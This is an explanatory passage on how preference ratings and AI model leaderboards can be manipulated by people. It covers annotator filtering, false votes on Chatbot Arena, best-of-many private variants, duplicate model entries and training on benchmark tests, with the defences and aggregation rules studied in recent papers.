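A developer may prefer to drop unreliable raters instead of paying for honesty. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many labels don't express a preference. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot replies, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, one annotator gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for the same way of sabotaging a nuclear reactor. Scores for similar items differed by at least 15 points in 20% of comparisons in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms.

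Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half. Removing inconsistent annotators therefore pushes the ratings up, which should not happen if inconsistency were only random noise around a shared view. The abstract describes the 13-point gap between the halves as the effect of filtering, but if both halves gave equally many ratings, removing the less consistent one would raise the average by about 6.6 points.

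The filter therefore affects whose standard of harm the model learns. Suppose six people call a prompt harmless and four call it harmful. If the filter removes three of the six, the majority verdict becomes harmful, four to three. Removing a rater sets their weight to zero, so the filter is part of the rule for combining preferences, as is a leaderboard's removal of suspicious votes. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces better reward models.

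Consistency also may not reliably show who has thought about the question. A person who thinks most prompts are very harmful gives scores near 100, where there is little room to vary, which could explain part of the 13-point gap. A strategic rater who wants a stricter model can also easily pass a consistency filter by rating every prompt 100.

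## Manipulated votes and test scores in model rankings

Checking raters is harder when anyone can vote, as on Chatbot Arena. The site began in 2023 as a research project at UC Berkeley, later became LMArena, and took the name Arena in January 2026. A user types a prompt, reads answers from two randomly drawn models without seeing their names, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site then reveals the names. A Bradley–Terry fit to all the votes gives each model a score, which determines its rank.

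On the site's scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 10 points means a 51.4% chance of winning. The leading models are closely matched. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, report that the first-ranked model beat the twentieth only 58% of the time, which is equivalent to a lead of about 56 points, or about 3 points per place on average. Customers and investors pay attention to the ranking, so a developer has good reason to want even a few extra points.

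### Votes cast to promote a model

In January 2025, two studies estimated how many false votes an attacker would need to manipulate a model ranking. Both simulated the attack on old voting records rather than the live site. They assumed that an attacker can often tell which model wrote an answer, even though the site hides the names.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers at Google and four universities, estimates that an attacker could manipulate the rankings with roughly a thousand votes. The attacker recognises the target model 95% of the time and votes only when that model seems to appear.

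| Change in rank | False votes | Contests the attacker must enter |
|---|---|---|
| Second to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The researchers write that moving a model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but their detailed results include exceptions. Raising the fourth-placed model to third took 1,236 votes, and lowering the third-placed model to fourth took 3,125.

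A thousand votes is less than 0.1% of the 1.7 million on record, but their effect depends on how many votes involve the target model and its neighbours in the ranking. If a model has 20,000 votes and has won half of them against equally strong opponents, another 700 wins raise its share to 51.7% and its score by about 12 points. If the models above it are 3 points apart, it gains about four places. With 80,000 votes on record for the model, the same 700 wins would add only 3 points.

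This attacker wastes most contests, because the target appears in only about one in 65. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) shows that votes in the other contests can also help the target. In a Bradley–Terry fit, every score depends on all the votes. If model C is just behind model B, a vote for A over B can put C ahead of B, even though C wasn't in that contest. The paper reports that this method can improve a model's rank with only hundreds of new votes.

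The two headline figures are counted differently. Min and colleagues include every contest the attacker enters, and on that basis the other study's figures are in the tens of thousands. But in Min and colleagues' main experiments, adding 20,000 votes raised the target by about ten places. An attacker who used only the target's contests raised it by four. Ten places for 20,000 votes is an average of 2,000 votes per place, so a few hundred are presumably enough only where models are nearly tied. Adding 100,000 honest votes at the same time reduced the gain by at most about one place.

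The site could stop a vote from affecting models outside the contest by counting each pair of models separately. But 129 models make 8,256 pairs, so each pair would get only about 206 of the 1.7 million votes on average. The typical error in the gap between two models would be about 24 points, far more than the gap between neighbours in the ranking. The Bradley–Terry fit reduces this error by combining evidence from all pairs, which is also why a vote can affect models that were not in the contest.

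### Defences against false votes

The Google-led researchers compare defences by how much they add to the cost of an attack. If an attack takes N contests and each account may enter m of them, the cost is

(N/m) × cost per account + N × cost per contest + cost of preparation

with N/m rounded up. Without any defences, they estimate the total at about $440, almost all of it for preparation. Arena already had some protection, including bot detection. If each account could enter only 100 contests, moving a model from second to first would take 450 accounts. Requiring a new prompt for every vote would add about $2.20 per contest, or $99,000 in total. This would deter a developer less, since it may be able to recognise its own model's answers more cheaply.

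A site can also look for users whose votes differ from everyone else's. This catches an attacker who votes at random whenever the target is absent, but not one who follows the published ranking in those contests. The researchers therefore suggest publishing a ranking with small random errors, which an imitator would copy. Larger errors make attackers easier to catch but make the ranking less useful to everyone else.

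Min and colleagues tested a filter that discards a new vote if the losing model had more than a 70% chance of winning. The filter reduced the attacker's gain from nine or ten places to six or seven, but it also discards honest votes. If a model wins 75% of its honest contests against a weaker one, the filter removes the 25% it loses, so the model appears to win every time.

When the Google-led study appeared, the operator said it knew of no real attempt to manipulate the ranking. This is weak evidence that nobody had tried, because votes from someone imitating ordinary users would be hard to detect.

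### The best of many noisy scores

A developer can also climb the ranking without false votes by choosing which scores to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied records of 2 million contests and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that some developers privately tested several variants of a model and published only the best result. It attributes 27 private variants to Meta in the months before its Llama 4 release, and 10 to Google over the same period. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

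Suppose a developer tests two identical variants, and each score is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 points too low. A single score is right on average. The better of the two is too high unless both are too low, which happens a quarter of the time, so its average error is

¾ × 10 − ¼ × 10 = 5

With five variants, the best score is too high 31 times out of 32, and its average error is 9.4. Real errors roughly follow a bell curve, which has no upper limit, so the best score keeps rising as the developer adds variants.

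When a model faces equally strong opponents, its score is typically off by about 347/√n points after n votes, which is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. The table shows how far the highest score among identical variants exceeds their true score on average, if their errors are independent.

| Variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
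| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

At 3 points per place, 22 points are worth about seven places.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to the live site. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two variants of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Their simulations are less convincing because the reported size of the effect is inconsistent. They report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in a summary, but about 50 points from testing 20 in the main text.

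LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary choice of how much scores vary. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is close to the 14 in the table. It also points out, correctly, that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margin of error, but a developer who publishes the higher score benefits from that error. Hays and colleagues note that Arena did not allow ties in its ranking when they wrote.

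The operator also denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could test private variants, under a policy public since March 2024, and that testing helps developers find their best model. If the variants' true scores differ, part of the gain is real. Suppose the true scores and the errors each vary by 11 points. The best of ten variants then scores about 24 points above average, of which 12 are real and 12 are luck.

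New votes gradually shrink the part of a score that is due to luck. If luck has added 22 points to a variant's score after 1,000 votes and the variant then collects another 2,000, about 7 of those points remain when the site combines all the votes. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would label the model's score provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

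Arena's April 2026 rules go further in some respects. If a model was tested anonymously before release, its score is preliminary until it has enough fresh votes. Developers cannot stop a public model's test once the test has begun, and the site keeps a public list of retired models. But developers may still test several private variants and receive the results privately, and no rule requires them to publish the scores of variants they drop. Singh and colleagues had asked for all such scores to be public and for a limit on private variants, such as three at a time.

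### Entering more than one model

Even if every score is public, a developer can enter the same model several times under different names. Hays and colleagues prove that this can benefit the developer under the current method, because each copy has its own chance of a lucky score. They assume that all users judge by the same Bradley–Terry model, which is the most favourable case for the site.

One proposed remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, has each developer rank its own models. If the votes contradict the developer's order for some models, those models all get the lowest of their scores. For example, if a developer enters two identical copies of a model and ranks copy 1 above copy 2 before the votes come in, but copy 2 scores higher, both get copy 1's score.

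| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Final scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 is lucky | 1069 | 1052 | 1069 and 1052 |
| Copy 2 is lucky | 1052 | 1069 | 1052 and 1052 |

In both cases, the developer's best final score is the one that copy 1 got by itself, so the second copy adds nothing.

An additional copy still changes the contests other models take part in, so the method is only approximately strategy-proof. Compared with entering each distinct model once, a developer can gain at most a constant divided by √s from any other strategy, where s is the number of votes per pair of models. Quadrupling the votes halves this limit. Arena typically has only tens to hundreds of votes per pair, so the guarantee may be weak in practice.

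The remedy also doesn't cover a problem that arises when users disagree. Suppose three users prefer model A to model B, and two prefer B to A. B's developer then adds C, a slightly worse version of B. The first three users rank the models A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A.

| Wins | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without C | 3 | 2 | – |
| With C | 6 | 7 | 2 |

If every user compares every pair once, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks the models by their wins, as in a Borda count. Adding C puts B first because B gets five wins against C while A gets three. You-Rank-We-Rank does not change this ranking, because the developer honestly ranks B above C and the votes agree.

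*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) draws on such weaknesses of the Borda count to test three kinds of manipulation on Arena data: strategic voting, strategic nomination of models and strategic prompting. All three could substantially change models' positions in the ranking. The study used a smaller dataset than the one behind the full Arena ranking and mostly assumed that voters can identify the models.

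### Tests as voters

Many leaderboards rank models by their scores on a fixed set of tests instead of by user votes. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) treat such a benchmark as an election in which the tests are the voters and the models are the candidates. If a developer trains its model on a test's questions, that model's score on the test rises while the other models' scores stay the same. This resembles bribing a voter to move one candidate up the ballot.

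Strategy-proofness offers no protection against this, because a test has no preferences and the developer changes its ballot from outside. Gordienko and colleagues therefore ask how many tests a developer must train on before its model comes first. They compare four rules:

- *Arithmetic mean.* The model with the highest average score wins.
- *Median.* The model with the highest median score wins.
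- *Mean win rate.* On each test, a model's win rate is the share of models it equals or beats. The model with the highest average win rate wins.
- *Pairwise majority.* A model wins if it equals or beats each of the others on at least half the tests.

They took each model in turn as the one to promote, using 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tests, and 22 models on MMLU, which tests knowledge of 57 subjects. The table shows the median, across all models, of the number of tests a developer would have to train a model on to promote it.

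| Rule | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tests) | MMLU (57 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 13 | 16 |
| Median | 12 | 23 |
| Pairwise majority | 12 | 29 |
| Mean win rate | 22 | 44.5 |

An example with 24 tests shows where such numbers come from. Suppose the leader scores 77% on every test and the target scores 50%. If models are ranked by their mean score, the target has to make up a total of 24 × 27 = 648 percentage points. Training on a test raises its score on that test from 50% to 100%, so training on 13 tests is enough to overtake the leader.

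For the mean win rate, suppose the leader beats 95% of the other models on an average test and the target beats half of them. After training on k tests, the target's average win rate is

(k + 0.5 × (24 − k)) / 24

which reaches 95% only when k is 22. With thousands of models in the ranking, the leader loses almost nothing when one more model overtakes it on a test. The target must therefore do about as well as the leader across nearly the whole benchmark.

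### Why the median does poorly

The median resists a single rater who exaggerates, but a developer who trains on tests can change many scores. Gordienko and colleagues use a version of the median that takes the higher of the two middle scores. In the 24-test example, the target model therefore needs 12 scores of at least 77%, and its other 12 scores do not matter. It would come first even if it got 100% on 12 tests and 0% on the rest.

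When MMLU's 57 tests are aggregated by their median, a developer never needs to manipulate more than 29 of them. The typical number is 23, because a typical model already matches the best rival's median on about six tests.

A benchmark could rank models on a lower percentile of their scores, as Tournesol does with videos, so that developers need good results on more tests. If it used each model's fifth-lowest score, a developer would need good results on 20 of the 24 tests. The ranking would then depend heavily on each model's weakest results, and a few faulty tests could change it.

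The figures for a typical model also overstate how well the rules protect against strong models, which need to train on fewer tests to come first. On BIG-Bench Hard, about 44 models could come first under the mean after training on at most five tests. About 22 could do so under the mean win rate and about 15 under pairwise majority, so the mean win rate is not the most secure rule against these models.

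In other ways, the calculations make manipulation look too easy. Gordienko and colleagues assume that training on a test produces a perfect score on it and doesn't lower scores on other tests. Real training may produce a less than perfect score on the chosen tests and make the model worse on others.

The mean win rate ignores the size of a lead, so a lead of a tenth of a point counts as much as a lead of 40 points. A model's mean win rate also depends on which other models take part, as the Borda count does in the example with A, B and C. HELM, a set of benchmarks from Stanford, first used mean win rates. Its 2025 edition, HELM Capabilities, switched to mean scores, partly because of this dependence.

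### Computational hardness

In 1989, John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick suggested that a rule could instead be protected by the difficulty of manipulating it. Even if manipulation is possible in theory, it is a real threat only if a manipulator can work out how to do it.

Gordienko and colleagues prove that, under the Borda count, it is NP-hard to find which tests a model should train on to reach first place with the least effort. The same is true of the mean win rate, which gives the same ranking if there are no ties. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. This problem is hard because the model has to overtake every rival at once, and training on one test may help against some rivals but not others.

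The theorem offers little practical protection, because it concerns worst cases and large numbers of tests. A group of 24 tests has about 16.8 million subsets, which an ordinary computer can check one by one. Gordienko and colleagues used standard optimisation software to solve the problem exactly for all 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard and the 22 models on MMLU.

A developer may not need the cheapest set. If all tests cost the same, a fast method finds a set with at most one and a half times the minimum number of tests, plus one. If the minimum is five, the set has at most eight. A developer who can afford to train on every test doesn't need a method. With the arithmetic mean and equal costs, even the cheapest set is easy to find, because the developer chooses the tests with the most room for improvement.

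### Hidden tests, limits and publication

Hiding the questions makes it harder to train on them, but an evaluator has to send them to the model. Singh and colleagues point out that developers who run their own models can record every prompt that Arena users send to those models. Developers receive more prompts if they also enter private variants. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data.

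Renewing the questions makes memorised answers useless, but a developer can still train on the same kind of question. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. The operator replied that ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result is weak evidence about votes on Arena itself. Even so, training on similar prompts did raise the model's score on a fixed test.

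Limiting how many variants a developer can submit reduces the effect of luck on its best score. With 1,000 votes per variant, testing 3 identical variants instead of 27 lowers the expected overstatement of the best score from 22 points to about 9. A limit of three at a time is weaker than a limit on the total, because a developer can test three more the following month.

Publishing every result lets readers see that the top score was the best of 27, though it doesn't lower that score. They can also look at the average, which luck doesn't bias upwards. However, developers would have to reveal how their unreleased models performed, and some may prefer to stop testing them on the site.

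Moritz Hardt and Avrim Blum proposed the Ladder in 2015 for machine learning competitions, where participants submit many models to be scored on hidden data. It updates a participant's score on the leaderboard only if a new submission beats their previous best by a set margin, and it rounds the new score. Suppose the margin is one point and a participant's submissions score 71.2, 71.5, 71.4 and 73.1. The leaderboard shows 71, 71, 71 and 73. The participant cannot tell which of the first three was best, so they cannot improve their score by keeping whichever small changes happened to raise it. The Ladder does not stop someone who has obtained the hidden data, and a lucky score still counts if it beats the previous best by the margin.

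### Benchmarks as a game between developers

Gordienko and colleagues assume in their calculations that only one developer acts. In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) let all developers respond. A benchmark designer first chooses how to evaluate models. Several developers, whose models have unknown true quality, then decide how much to spend on improvements that raise only the benchmark score. The paper examines whether these choices lead to an equilibrium and whether the resulting ranking reflects true quality.

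Neither is guaranteed. Suppose, for example, that model X deserves a score of 70 and model Y deserves 68. Either developer can add 5 points by tuning its model to the benchmark, and first place is worth more to each than the tuning costs.

| X tunes | Y tunes | Scores (X, Y) | Who would change course |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 70, 68 | Y's developer, who could win with 73 |
| No | Yes | 70, 73 | X's developer, who could win with 75 |
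| Yes | Yes | 75, 73 | Y's developer, who is paying for nothing |
| Yes | No | 75, 68 | X's developer, who would win without tuning |

Whatever the two developers choose, one of them would do better by switching. Suppose the designer can change the tests so that tuning adds only one point, without changing the formula that combines their scores. Y can then no longer catch up with X, so neither developer has a reason to tune, and X comes first with its true score.

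Developers may also respond by improving their models in ways that users notice. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) studies how developers divide resources between capabilities when they all face the same evaluation, and how this affects the diversity of models. Improving a model in this way isn't cheating, but it can lead developers to neglect whatever the leaderboard doesn't measure.

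### Threats that no aggregation rule can remove

If a developer trains its model on every test and gets the highest score on all of them, any rule that meets the unanimity condition must rank that model first. Any rule that avoided this would also deny first place to a model that earned the same scores honestly. Someone who controls all the votes can likewise put any model first under a rule that meets the condition, and under ordinary majority voting, control of just over half is enough.

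Paid voters are a similar problem. The Google-led researchers concede that a rich attacker could hire many people who otherwise vote normally, and that preventing this would be almost impossible. The hired voters' false votes may look exactly like honest ones, in which case no formula based on the votes alone can give them less weight. Logins and limits on each account only make such a campaign more expensive.

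A rule also can't correct for results it never receives. If a developer tests 27 variants and publishes the score of only one, that score looks the same as a score from a developer who tested a single model. The operator needs a record of all the tests to tell the two cases apart.

Finally, voters may have rated a different model from the one that customers get. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard matched the one available to the public. Arena's 2026 rules let a developer list a model shortly before its public release only if the developer confirms in writing that the two versions are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.
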